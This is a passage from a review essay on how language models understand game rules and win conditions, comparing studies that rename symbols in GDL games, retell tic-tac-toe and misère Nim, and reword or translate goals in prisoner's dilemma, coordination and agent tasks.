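| `opponent` | `term14` | `calmcompass` | `Uivv5E` |

The numbers change too, so a model can no longer assume that row 3 comes after row 2 and has to find the rule that orders the rows.

### Where the loss was mild

The published results on renaming cover only the simulation task with given moves. These are the shares of exact answers after five moves:

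| Names | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.734 | 0.591 | 0.389 | 0.133 |
| Random strings | 0.643 | 0.411 | 0.079 | 0.059 |
| Placeholders | 0.583 | 0.427 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary words | 0.523 | 0.313 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where it gave about an eighth fewer exact answers. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11 in a game-by-game comparison of scores). With ordinary words, it gave more than a quarter fewer exact answers, which chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.0005).

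The drops in exact scores were more than "mild" for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS. Flash lost between 28% and 47% of its exact answers. GPT-OSS lost about four fifths with random strings or placeholders and nearly all with ordinary words. Llama's losses weren't statistically significant, but it had few exact answers to begin with. Flash's overlap score fell less, from 0.843 to 0.774 at its lowest, while GPT-OSS's fell from 0.688 to 0.345 or lower.

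Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap score rose from 0.865 to 0.898 when random strings replaced the original names, while its exact score fell. The overlap score rose partly because some answers with the original names had scored zero for bad formatting. In a game called Battlebrushes, the model repeatedly misplaced brackets in answers that had the right facts. With the original names, its overlap and exact scores for this game were both 0.300, so every answer that wasn't perfect scored zero.

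Single games moved in both directions. The exact scores change in steps of 0.05, which suggests 20 test cases per game, so small differences mean little. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's differences were large:

| Game | Original | Random strings | Placeholders | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Othello | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Checkers | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
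| Platform Jumpers | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Battlebrushes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The checkers result probably reflects an unlucky sample with the original names, because the model scored 1.00 after four moves and 0.95 after seven. The collapse in Othello looks real, because it happened with ordinary words but not with the other two kinds of name, and two closely related games in the collection showed the same pattern.

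Llama's results are stranger, because replacing the original names with random strings hurt it in one game and helped it in another. It simulated Connect Four exactly in 95% of cases with the original names but never with random strings. In a large version of tic-tac-toe, random strings raised its score from 55% to 100%. If Llama had only been remembering familiar games, both scores should have fallen.

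### Why ordinary words did the most damage

Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models misread rules when a word's everyday meaning conflicts with its role in the rules. Random strings and placeholders avoid this conflict because they have no everyday meaning, but placeholders such as `term12` and `term14` look more alike and are easier to mix up.

This fits the averages, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers took the ordinary words from subjects such as nature, geography and furniture, and most of the words have nothing to do with the games. Calling a cell `openvessel` is odd, but it doesn't suggest a wrong rule. A direct test would give a word the opposite of its usual role, for example by naming the black pieces `white`, and compare the result with that for an unrelated word of the same length. The same test for goals would name the losing pattern `victory`.

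Replacing the original names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact score more in longer simulations, by 0.089 after one move and by 0.181 after ten. Świechowski and colleagues think that familiar names help a model keep track of which symbol stands for what. If so, at least part of the loss comes from difficulty tracking the symbols rather than from failing to recall the game.

### Rules that the models added

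Some errors show more about how models read rules than average scores do. In the GDL description of Farmers, a trading game, when a player buys or grows one kind of goods, no rule carries over the other kinds the player holds. GDL drops any fact that no rule renews, so the player loses those goods. This is almost certainly an oversight by the game's author, but the game is still playable, and the correct answer is that the goods are gone.

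The models simulated the game as if the missing rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention during the simulation that the rules were missing, but it pointed this out when Świechowski and colleagues asked it directly whether the description contained mistakes.

The models made a similar error in two small versions of checkers. The opening positions list both the black and the white squares, but the update rules renew only the black ones, where the pieces move. The white squares should vanish after the first move, but the models often kept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the next position correctly every time when given a position from the middle of the smaller game, but it never got a fully correct position after five moves from the opening.

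The scores with changed names suggest that familiar words didn't cause the errors. In the smaller checkers game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact score stayed at zero with all three kinds of new name. In Farmers, it scored 0.30 with the original names, 0.35 with random strings, 0.30 with placeholders and 0.15 with ordinary words. A model that kept the goods only because it knew about wheat and markets should have done better with random strings. The errors fit a more general expectation, unaffected by renaming, that things stay where they are until something removes them, which is the opposite of GDL's convention.

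A model that silently repairs rules might also repair an unusual goal. In misère tic-tac-toe, for example, the rule that gives `xplayer` 0 points for a line of crosses looks like a typing error to anyone who knows the ordinary game.

The study can't confirm or exclude this, because its four tasks depended only on the rules for the opening position, legal moves and updates, not on those for `goal` or `terminal`. The 35 games included "suicide" versions of Connect Four, Othello, large tic-tac-toe, and dots and boxes, a label that GGP collections use for games in which the usual aim is reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position after five moves in every test of both the ordinary and the suicide version of Connect Four. It would have got the same scores if it had treated four in a row as a win in both.

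### Tic-tac-toe as addition and as a river crossing

A study of play puts more weight on the goal, since a player has to know what wins in order to choose good moves. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, mainly propose a way for models to learn from past games. To find out whether the models' mistakes came from faulty memories of familiar games, they also retold tic-tac-toe in four ways, all in English:

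- **Hidden:** the rules are the same, but the marks are B and W and the text doesn't name the game.
- **Numbers:** players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.
- **Shifted numbers:** every number is 5 higher, and the winning total is 30.
- **River:** two players want to cross a river 15 units wide in three jumps. They take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and a player wins when three of the claimed lengths add up to 15.

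The versions with numbers are tic-tac-toe because of the magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the eight lines of this square. Claiming 5 is the same move as taking the centre. Adding 5 to every number adds 15 to the sum of each set, so the new total is 30.

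These retellings replace the win condition along with everything else. In the river story, a reader might think that jumps of 7 and 8 cross the river because they add up to 15, but winning requires three jumps.

Each model played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent and moved first in half of them. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it, and left out positions where every legal move was equally good. They also counted how often the summaries of a model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. In the table, the percentage of optimal moves comes first and the percentage of summaries naming the game follows in brackets:

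| Model | Ordinary | Hidden | Numbers | Shifted numbers | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83.0) | 88.8 (93.1) | 78.5 (42.4) | 84.4 (48.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (99.8) | 99.1 (92.2) | 99.1 (25.6) | 70.3 (18.9) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 (94.4) | 90.1 (95.1) | 77.9 (53.9) | 83.5 (73.6) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 (36.4) | 96.7 (58.8) | 97.1 (58.1) | 95.3 (85.9) |
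| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (99.1) | 100 (83.1) | 99.5 (41.4) | 100 (75.6) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (99.6) | 98.6 (63.3) | 72.1 (43.5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49.4) | 100 (58.0) | 99.5 (43.5) | 99.1 (71.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (97.6) | 100 (99.3) | 100 (82.7) | 100 (97.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 (42.2) | 100 (91.0) | 93.7 (27.7) | 95.9 (76.4) |

The paper's main comparison leaves out the last three models, which are the strongest, because they already played the ordinary game almost perfectly. An appendix includes them.

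### Playing well without naming the game

Most models' play changed little from version to version. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models weren't relying only on remembered positions. Their main example is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its summaries when the numbers were shifted, yet made optimal moves 99.1% of the time.

The models reached these results by writing much more text. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 807 tokens (short pieces of text) per move in the ordinary game and 3,588 in the river version. GLM-5.2's average rose from 3,772 to 13,868. Most of this text is reasoning, which suggests that the models either translated the unfamiliar description into something they could play or worked out the answer from scratch.

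The game is small enough to play by calculating. A player who holds 7 and 9 in the shifted version can subtract both from 30 and see that 14 would win. This may be easier for a language model than spotting a line in a grid written out as text. That would explain why seven of the nine models did better with numbers than on the ordinary board, and why the other two, GPT-OSS and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no worse. Rada and Lisý instead suggest that the models have probably seen the magic square before, since it is a famous puzzle.

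How often a model names a game is also a poor measure of how often it recognises it. Rada and Lisý treat their figures as a lower limit, since a model can recognise a game without mentioning it, and the figures for the hidden version show that this limit can be well below the true rate. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in 49% of the summaries when the only changes were the marks and the missing title, but in 71% when the game was about crossing a river. Tic-tac-toe is unlikely to be easier to recognise in a river crossing than in a three-by-three grid, so the model probably mentions the name when the comparison helps it and otherwise just plays.

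The river results also fit the conclusion less well than the rest. The two models that named the game least often, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, played worst. Flash Lite's mistakes rose from about 4 per 100 moves to about 30. With shifted numbers, there is no such pattern across the models. So recognition may matter more when a story hides the structure than when plain arithmetic is enough. A better test would compare the moves where a model named the game with the moves where it didn't, though models may also discuss the game more on harder moves.

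Flash Lite and Qwen may also have misread the story's goal, for instance by counting any crossing as a win. The share of optimal moves can't distinguish such a misreading from poor calculation.

Memory may still help in the ordinary game. Against the perfect opponent, GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 games and failed to produce a valid move in 8. Against a weaker program using Monte Carlo tree search, it drew only 68 and failed in 23. Rada and Lisý suspect that the weaker program led the games into positions that rarely appear in training data.

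### Nim with a goal that goes against the story

The same study retold Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile. Rada and Lisý used the misère version, in which the player who takes the last stone loses, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The second player can always win from there. The retellings keep the reversed goal:

- **Light bulbs:** players dim four bulbs, and the player who switches off the last light loses.
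- **Adding:** players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes, and the player who completes them loses.
- **Escape:** players move four characters away from a danger, and the player who helps the last one to safety loses.

In most stories the aim is to rescue the last person, so the everyday meaning of the escape story conflicts with the game's rule. The models still followed the rule: GPT-OSS made 99.4% optimal moves, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all made 100%. The models had the most trouble with the adding version, but even there the lowest score was 91.7%, from GPT-OSS.

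These figures are better evidence about goals than most. The right moves in ordinary and misère Nim are the same until only one pile has more than one stone. If the piles are then 1, 1 and 4, the right move in misère Nim is to reduce the 4 to 1, which leaves three single stones and forces the opponent to take the last one. A player who believes that taking the last stone wins will instead remove the whole pile of 4 and lose.

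A player on course to win faces this choice once in every game. Judging from the published margins of error, the scores count about three moves per winnable game. A model that reversed the goal but otherwise played perfectly would therefore get about two thirds of those moves right. The models scored far above that on the adding version, so none can have consistently reversed the goal there.

The models also recognised Nim more reliably than tic-tac-toe. In the adding version, seven of the nine models named Nim in at least 89% of the summaries. GPT-5.4 named it in 76% and played perfectly, and GLM-5.2 named it in 71% and played the optimal move 99.2% of the time. A model that recognises Nim can use a known formula for the best move, but the formula for the ordinary game is wrong at the end of the misère version. To play these endings correctly, the models also had to notice which version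 they were playing.

### The same model in both studies

Both studies tested GPT-OSS 120B. New names cut its rate of exact simulation in GDL games from 0.389 to below 0.09. In the retold versions of tic-tac-toe, its share of optimal moves never fell below 77.9%, compared with 90.1% in the ordinary game. Because the model was the same, the difference between the studies' results must come from the tests.

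GPT-OSS's main difficulty seems to have been working out the opening position from the rules and writing it down correctly. With the original names, its exact score was 0.347 after one move, but it scored 0.806 when it received the current position and had to apply a single move. The length of the simulation doesn't explain its weak starting score, because it scored about the same after five moves (0.389) and ten (0.351). In the retold games, the software supplied the position before every move.

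The scoring differs just as much. A GDL position can contain dozens of facts, and one wrong fact makes the whole answer a failure. In tic-tac-toe, several moves may be optimal, so a player who partly misreads the position can still choose one. The retold games are also much smaller than many of the 35 GDL games.

The new names also differed in kind. Rada and Lisý replaced one meaningful description with another. Their river, jump and light bulb are sensible parts of a coherent story, which a reader can use to keep track of the game. Świechowski and colleagues removed the meaning or substituted unrelated meanings, using names such as `openvessel` and `calmcompass` that don't belong to any story. The models in the retold games could also reason at length before each move, with the effort set to high wherever a model had such a setting.

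Model strength still matters within each study. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least in the GDL games, and the three strongest models in the other study dropped by no more than two percentage points in any retelling of tic-tac-toe. But a model that plays perfectly in every version may have found the game too easy, and larger games could still reveal a difference. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest in the GDL tests, is now well behind them, so its losses with changed names don't reliably predict how they would do.

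## What paraphrase and translation do to the goal a model reads

People also reword rules without meaning to disguise or change the game, as when they shorten a rulebook, tidy its grammar or translate it. If a language model then plays differently, the new text may have a slightly different meaning, it may be ambiguous, so that two models interpret it differently, or the model may have misunderstood a clear text. Only the last counts as a misread goal. Changed moves alone don't show which of these happened, and most studies of paraphrase and translation have recorded only moves or task success.

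### One end rule in seven wordings

Many games have some version of the rule "The last player able to move wins." Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins, and the sentence seems clear.

It is less clear on a board where pieces block each other. For example, suppose a strip of three squares has a black piece on the first and a white piece on the second. It is Black's turn, but a piece can only move one square to the right, onto an empty square, so Black is blocked. If the game stops when the player to move is stuck, White wins. If a stuck player passes instead, White must move to the third square and Black follows to the second. Neither can then move, and Black wins because it moved last.

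The sentence therefore allows two win conditions, which the table calls "stop when stuck" and "pass when stuck". They always give the same winner on the pile of stones, but opposite winners on the strip.

| Change | Wording | Win conditions it admits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The last player able to move wins. | Stop when stuck; pass when stuck |
| Active and passive | Whoever moves last wins. / The game is won by whoever moves last. | The same two, for both sentences |
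| Negated | A player who cannot move does not win. | The stuck player loses; or the game is a tie |
| Stated as a loss | The first player unable to move loses. | Stop when stuck |
| Unfamiliar terms | Normal play applies. | The last player to move wins; or, for a reader who doesn't know the term, whatever is usual in this game |
| Goal placed late | (after rules for moving and passing) The last player able to do so wins. | The last player able to move; or the last player able to pass |
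| German | Der letzte Spieler, der ziehen kann, gewinnt. | The same two as the original; in a game with cards, also the last player able to draw one |

Rewriting a rule in the passive voice doesn't change the goal as long as the rule still states who wins. But the passive lets a writer leave the winner out, as in "The game is won when no moves remain."

Restating the rule as a loss doesn't change the game with the pile of stones. It does change the game on the strip, because it settles a question that the original left open: Black, the first player unable to move, loses. With three players the change is greater, because the original rule determines one winner and the new version determines only one loser.

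Mathematicians use "normal play" for games in which the last player to move wins. Someone who learned Nim with the rule that the last stone loses could easily take "normal" to mean that rule. The opposite term, "misère play", can also be misread. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026) defines it to mean that the player who makes the last move loses or, equivalently, that a player with no legal move wins. *Fjords is hard on honeycomb trees* (2026) uses the second form, but also considers "misère scoring", in which the lower score wins. In a game with points, an instruction to play the misère version could mean either. In English, as in GDL and Ludii, a small edit turns the normal rule into the misère rule. In "The first player unable to move loses", it is enough to change "loses" to "wins".

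Moving the whole sentence to the end of the rules wouldn't change its meaning, so any change in how a model interpreted it would be the model's mistake. But writers who move a sentence usually shorten it too, and the meaning of "do so" then depends on whatever comes before it. The German version is ambiguous in a way an English author wouldn't notice, because *ziehen* means both making a move and drawing a card.

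### A translation that reversed the goal

A fault of this kind got into a widely cited set of experiments. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that has language models play classic games from economics. The researchers ran two games with four models in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Native speakers edited machine translations of the English prompts. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects each choose whether to betray the other, the models' penalties differed between languages. Buscemi and colleagues suggested that the models might have trouble interpreting the game in some languages.

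Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, reused the prompts and reported a different problem. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties, as the English one does, but tell the model to maximise its reward. The table shows a player's own penalty in one round:

| Own choice | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
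| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 |

A player who wants low numbers should always choose A, because 6 is less than 10 and 0 is less than 2, while one who wants high numbers should always choose B. The researchers count A as betrayal and B as cooperation. So a model that took the Arabic or Chinese goal sentence literally and chose the highest numbers would be counted as cooperating when it was maximizing its own score.

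It is unclear whether this happened. The most cooperative language differed from model to model, so the faulty sentence can't have pushed every model strongly towards B. Han and colleagues treat the five versions as five different prompts and don't attribute differences in cooperation to language alone. If the 2025 experiments used the same sentence, the same caution applies to their Arabic and Chinese results.

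The fault doesn't affect *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), which used only English and Vietnamese and concluded that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. But the paper describes the numbers in the table as payoffs and ranks 10 as the best, which would make A the cooperative choice, and then counts A as betrayal. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since Han and colleagues, many of whom worked on both papers, later call the same numbers penalties. It shows that even people who know the game can easily lose track of whether higher numbers are better or worse.

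All three studies measured moves or scores. Han and colleagues checked that their records matched the penalties, but they note that this check doesn't test whether the models understood the game.

Their main experiment avoids the translation problem by comparing decisions within one language and changing only the size of the numbers. They multiplied every penalty by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best move unchanged for a player who cares only about penalties. Across 200,000 decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of cooperation varied between 37% and 45%, and Grok 4.20's between 27% and 91%. Grok varied most in English, by 85.5 percentage points. These results don't prove that Grok misread the goal, because it may have correctly interpreted lower penalties as better but given them less weight when the largest was 0.1.

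### Cooperative with whom?

Han and colleagues also told each model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 235B cooperated in 7% of its decisions when told to be cooperative and in 80% when told to be selfish. Grok 4.20 also cooperated more when told to be selfish, though the difference was smaller.

The researchers think the most likely explanation, though they don't claim to have established it, is an ambiguity in the story. The players are suspects under interrogation, so "cooperative" could mean loyal to the other suspect or helpful to the police. A model that used the second meaning would betray its partner, and the researchers would record the opposite of the behavior they had asked for.

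The same figures could also arise if the model mistook the penalties for points to collect. Told to be selfish, it would then choose B, which brings higher numbers whatever the other player does, and the researchers would count that as cooperation. This would be a clear misreading of the English prompt, which says to minimise penalties, but the wording of the Arabic and Chinese prompts makes this reading more natural. Asking Qwen whether 10 was better or worse for it than 0 would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers recorded only moves.

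### Clear rules, wrong winners

The best evidence that models misread clear win conditions comes from finished games, where nobody has to plan a move. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) tested 14 models that accept both images and text on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and dots and boxes. For each game, Alam generated 300 finished boards, none of them draws, and asked the models who had won or lost under the ordinary rule and under its reverse. In Reversi, for example, Alam told the models either that the player with more pieces wins or that the player with fewer pieces wins.

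Alam also changed the words for the outcome. One version replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented tags KAP and POM, and another used the tags but explained that KAP was a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one. Further tests showed the board as text, or asked only about the board, such as who had more pieces. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, where guessing between the two players would give 50%:

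| Prompt | Ordinary rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Invented tags | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Invented tags, with their meaning | 66.2 | 53.5 |
| Board as text, no image | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Question about the board only | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| "Winner" and "loser", with written reasoning | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Invented tags, with written reasoning | 84.8 | 84.1 |

The boards were the same under both rules, and the models answered questions about them almost equally well, so misreading the boards can't explain the 14.6-point gap in the first row. The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt labeled a player with fewer pieces "KAP" instead of the winner, and it returned when the prompt described KAP as good. The models applied the reversed rule much better when they didn't have to call the usual loser a winner.

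Molmo2-4B, a small open model, got 22% right under the reversed rule in Reversi, where guessing would get about half right. It scored so low because it usually gave the answer that would have been correct under the ordinary rule. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under the reversed rules, mainly because of Connect Four.

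The order of the text and the picture in the prompt also mattered. In ten open models, the gap between the rules was 21.4 points when the text came first and 13.2 points when it came second. With written reasoning, the order made little difference. The text contained both the rule and the question, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placing the goal late.

Alam also trained models on only one of the two rules. They improved on that rule and got worse at the opposite one. Training on both rules improved their results more generally. Practice can therefore strengthen the familiar reading, whichever of the two rules that is.

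These results look worse than Rada and Lisý's for retold misère Nim, where models mostly followed the reversed goal, but the Nim players could reason at length and several were stronger models. In Alam's tests, written reasoning raised accuracy under the reversed rule by more than 20 points, but most of the accuracy gap between the rules remained.

### The same game in German

Translation is harder to judge when players have to guess what a partner will do. In November 2026, researchers at Oxford published a study of cooperation between models that had no chance to agree on a plan: Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one of their games, Cat & Dog, two players called Alice and Bob share all points. A wall separates them, and Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side. She has four options:

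- stop the game for 1 point
- pay 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal
- turn on a light that Bob can see
- leave the light off

Unless Alice has stopped the game, Bob either stops for half a point or guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall therefore brings a safe 5 points. Using the light could bring 10, but only if both players interpret it the same way.

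Hayler and colleagues asked each model for its move 100 times in each situation. They then repeated this with red and blue lights in place of "on" and "off", and again with the whole description in German, keeping the points the same. With coloured lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also stopped the game more often as Alice, and even more often in German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending signals that gave Bob little or no information about the animal.

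Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models can't reason robustly about the game and that its wording influences them arbitrarily. That is a fair verdict on the models' play, but the experiment measured moves, and a player who understands the goal perfectly might still react to the words. "On" and "off" suggest that one signal is an action and the other is not, and using red and blue lights removes this hint. Translation into German can also change play. Some of the study's agents wrote their strategies as computer code and matched signals to animals in alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog", but *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so an agent using this method could attach the light to the other animal after translation without misreading anything.

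Qwen3-14B's choice to stop the game is more suspicious, because it took 1 point when removing the wall would normally have earned 5. It may have misunderstood the scoring, for example by counting the points lost on the wall but not the 10 points that follow. It may also have distrusted Bob, which would explain its moves equally well.

Bargaining experiments show that models' behaviour can change with language even when the written goal stays the same. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,320 games between older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers kept the rules in English and either told the models to speak and bargain in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, or gave no instruction about language. In one game, a player proposes how to divide 100 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Acceptance fell from 93.1% in English to 86.7%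 in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 43.3 units in English and 38.0 in Punjabi.

Rewording the instruction about language, or writing it in the target language, left these patterns mostly intact. The study measured offers, agreements and payoffs. Every model read the same English rules, so a mistranslated goal can't explain the differences. So if researchers also translate the rules and find different moves, they can't assume that the models read a different goal.

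### Agents that know the word and miss the object

Tests of agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, provide more evidence on paraphrase. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful of these tests, because it measured understanding and success separately. The agents work in a simulated household and receive instructions such as "put a book in sidetable". The researchers rewrote each of 226 instructions in 29 ways, producing 6,554 paraphrases.

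Every model did worse, losing 21% to 52% of its original success rate. One small model, trained by trial and error on the standard instructions, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Replacing an object's name with a synonym, such as "novel" for "book", lowered success the most. Phrasings that didn't sound like commands, such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?", also lowered it. Kim and colleagues intended all the paraphrases to keep the task the same, but someone who heard that question could reasonably just answer it, so part of this loss may come from ambiguous wording.

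When Kim and colleagues gave the larger trained models a complete list of household objects and asked which one a synonym meant, the models were right nearly 80% of the time, but they usually completed fewer than 20% of the household tasks that used synonyms. At steps where the object was in view, the trained agents picked it up more than 90% of the time if the instruction used its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time if it used a synonym.

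An agent looking for a novel might reasonably leave a book where it is, because an object labelled "novel" could be in the next drawer. Kim and colleagues built a program that estimates when further searching is unlikely to find a better match, then puts the object's own label into the instruction. It raised success with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points without changing the trained models. For games, this suggests that a model could explain a win condition correctly and still not use it when choosing a move. The comparison is loose, because the quiz covered single words and not whole goals.

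Other tests found much smaller effects:

- *ManagerBench* (2025) has models choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm. Rewording only the goal changed scores by about five points at most in four models. The test measured choices.
- *Memento No More* (2025) reworded hints about how to carry out tasks. Average success was 91.8% with the original hints and 91.9% with the new ones.
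- *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) put each of five instructions about how to behave, from prohibitive to permissive, in three wordings. In both a bargaining and a sales task, the largest effect of the instructions was only about 1.2 times the smallest. The test measured behaviour.

Of these, only *ManagerBench* reworded a goal, so it is the best evidence that ordinary rewording often doesn't change the goal a model reads. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which measured task success, found that sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models and tasks. Misinterpretations did less harm when a task allowed only a few valid sequences of actions. Small board games also offer few moves, so they may hide misreadings in the same way, though the study didn't test this.

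Paraphrase can also cause errors in the software around a model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested versions of an agent with and without a separate program that checked whether a requested step was allowed or already done. New phrasings hurt only the versions with the program, which could wrongly report that a step was already done, causing the agent to skip it. The study also included requests that could refer to either of two steps, and counted asking for clarification as the right response. This is a rare test of whether a model notices an ambiguity, although it too scored actions and task success.

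Two benchmarks in several languages have the same limitation. They measured whether agents completed their tasks, and an agent could fail because it misread the goal, misunderstood a tool or made a mistake along the way. *MAPS* (2025) compared agents in English and eleven other languages. The agents' results in mathematics were stable across languages, but outside English they did worse on tasks that depended more on language. *SEATauBench* (2026) described an agent's tools in up to five languages at once, and the average share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 68% to 55%. As languages were added, more of the tools were described in a language other than English, so the mixture itself may not have caused the drop.

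The translation may also be wrong. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) describes a test question whose correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba. The Arabic version gave the answer as the word for a lion cub, so an agent that answered correctly would have been marked wrong. Correcting such errors changed the agents' measured performance considerably.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have changed only the wording of a win condition and then asked models what that condition was. Alam comes closest, but asked models who had won instead of how to win, and changed the words for the outcome while keeping the rule's grammar and language the same.

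Predictions for the seven wordings of the end rule therefore have to come from related results. Switching between active and passive probably matters little, judging by *ManagerBench*. Alam's results suggest that "The first player unable to move wins" would cause more mistakes than a version with neutral tags, because the winner is a player who seems to have failed. A model might be able to define "normal play" but still not apply it, as happened with Kim's agents and synonyms. For German, the existing studies show changes in moves but give almost no basis for predicting which goal a model would read.

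These predictions are based mostly on models that are now well behind the best, and stronger ones may make fewer mistakes about clear rules. But even a stronger model won't be able to tell what happens to a stuck player on the three-square strip, because the original sentence leaves that out.

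## Telling a misread goal from weak play

A model that loses at misère tic-tac-toe by completing a line may have misread the rule or overlooked the line. Most tests of language models on unfamiliar games produce only a table of results, which shows the loss but not its cause.

### What win rates leave out

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced gg-bench, a collection of 126 two-player games invented by OpenAI's o1. The model wrote 1,000 rulebooks, then code for each game and a description of the possible moves. For each game, the researchers trained an opponent by having it play against itself for a million steps. It earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss according to the game's code, so it learned the goal without reading the rules. In the tests, it simulated 100 continuations before every move.

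Most of the 1,000 games failed the checks. Some crashed, and others never ended, often because o1's code tested for a win incorrectly. The researchers also saved four versions of each opponent during training and kept a game only if one version beat another in more than 80% of their matches. The losing version became the language models' opponent, so a good enough player could beat it. Combat games fell from 31.1% of the collection to 9.4%, probably because their win conditions are hard to describe and program.

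Each language model received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played every game 30 times. Ordinary models won between 7.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 9.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of their matches. Among models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. All seven models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

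The reasoning models may have planned better or read the rules more carefully. The published breakdown of GPT-4o's failures doesn't show which, because it only distinguishes defeats, draws and illegal moves. Even a full record of a match doesn't always show whether a player misread the rules or planned badly. In Cross Over, a player wins either by invading the opponent's territory or by eliminating all the opponent's pieces. In one match, o1 traded pieces, left its own territory undefended and lost to an invasion. Verma and colleagues blame poor foresight, which is the more likely explanation, but a player who had missed the invasion rule might have made the same moves.

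A mismatch between the rulebook and the code would cause a different problem, because a model that read the rules correctly would pursue a goal the code doesn't reward. The researchers checked ten games by hand and found no mismatch. That is reassuring, but up to about a quarter of the collection could still contain errors.

For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuild 100 popular phone and computer games as short browser games, which the researchers played and corrected. Seven models and 106 people then played for two minutes of game time, and the software paused every second to give the models time to generate their moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, averaged over all games. In 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median.

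A model could score near zero because it misread the goal, or because it understood the goal but played too poorly to reach it. Ying and colleagues rated how heavily each game relies on seven abilities, and found that the models did worst in games that require memory, planning or learning how the game's world works. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main problem, because the models did about as badly in games that need little coordination. But understanding the goal isn't one of the seven abilities, so the ratings can't show how often a model misread it.

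The Connect Four results from Rada and Lisý are easier to interpret. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, and none of their ten games against Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. The wins rule out a misreading in which four in a row loses, because a model that avoided making four in a row could hardly win every game. The defeats alone would have fit that misreading. The models needed only 4.9 to 5.9 moves on average to win, and the minimum is four, so they must have been building a line almost from the start.

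A smaller misreading could still pass unnoticed. A player who thought diagonals didn't count in Connect Four could beat a random player in five moves and then lose to a stronger opponent's diagonals. Models that know the game well are very unlikely to make this mistake, but in a new game, we couldn't tell from the same two results whether a model had misread the goal or just played weakly.

### The same moves under opposite goals

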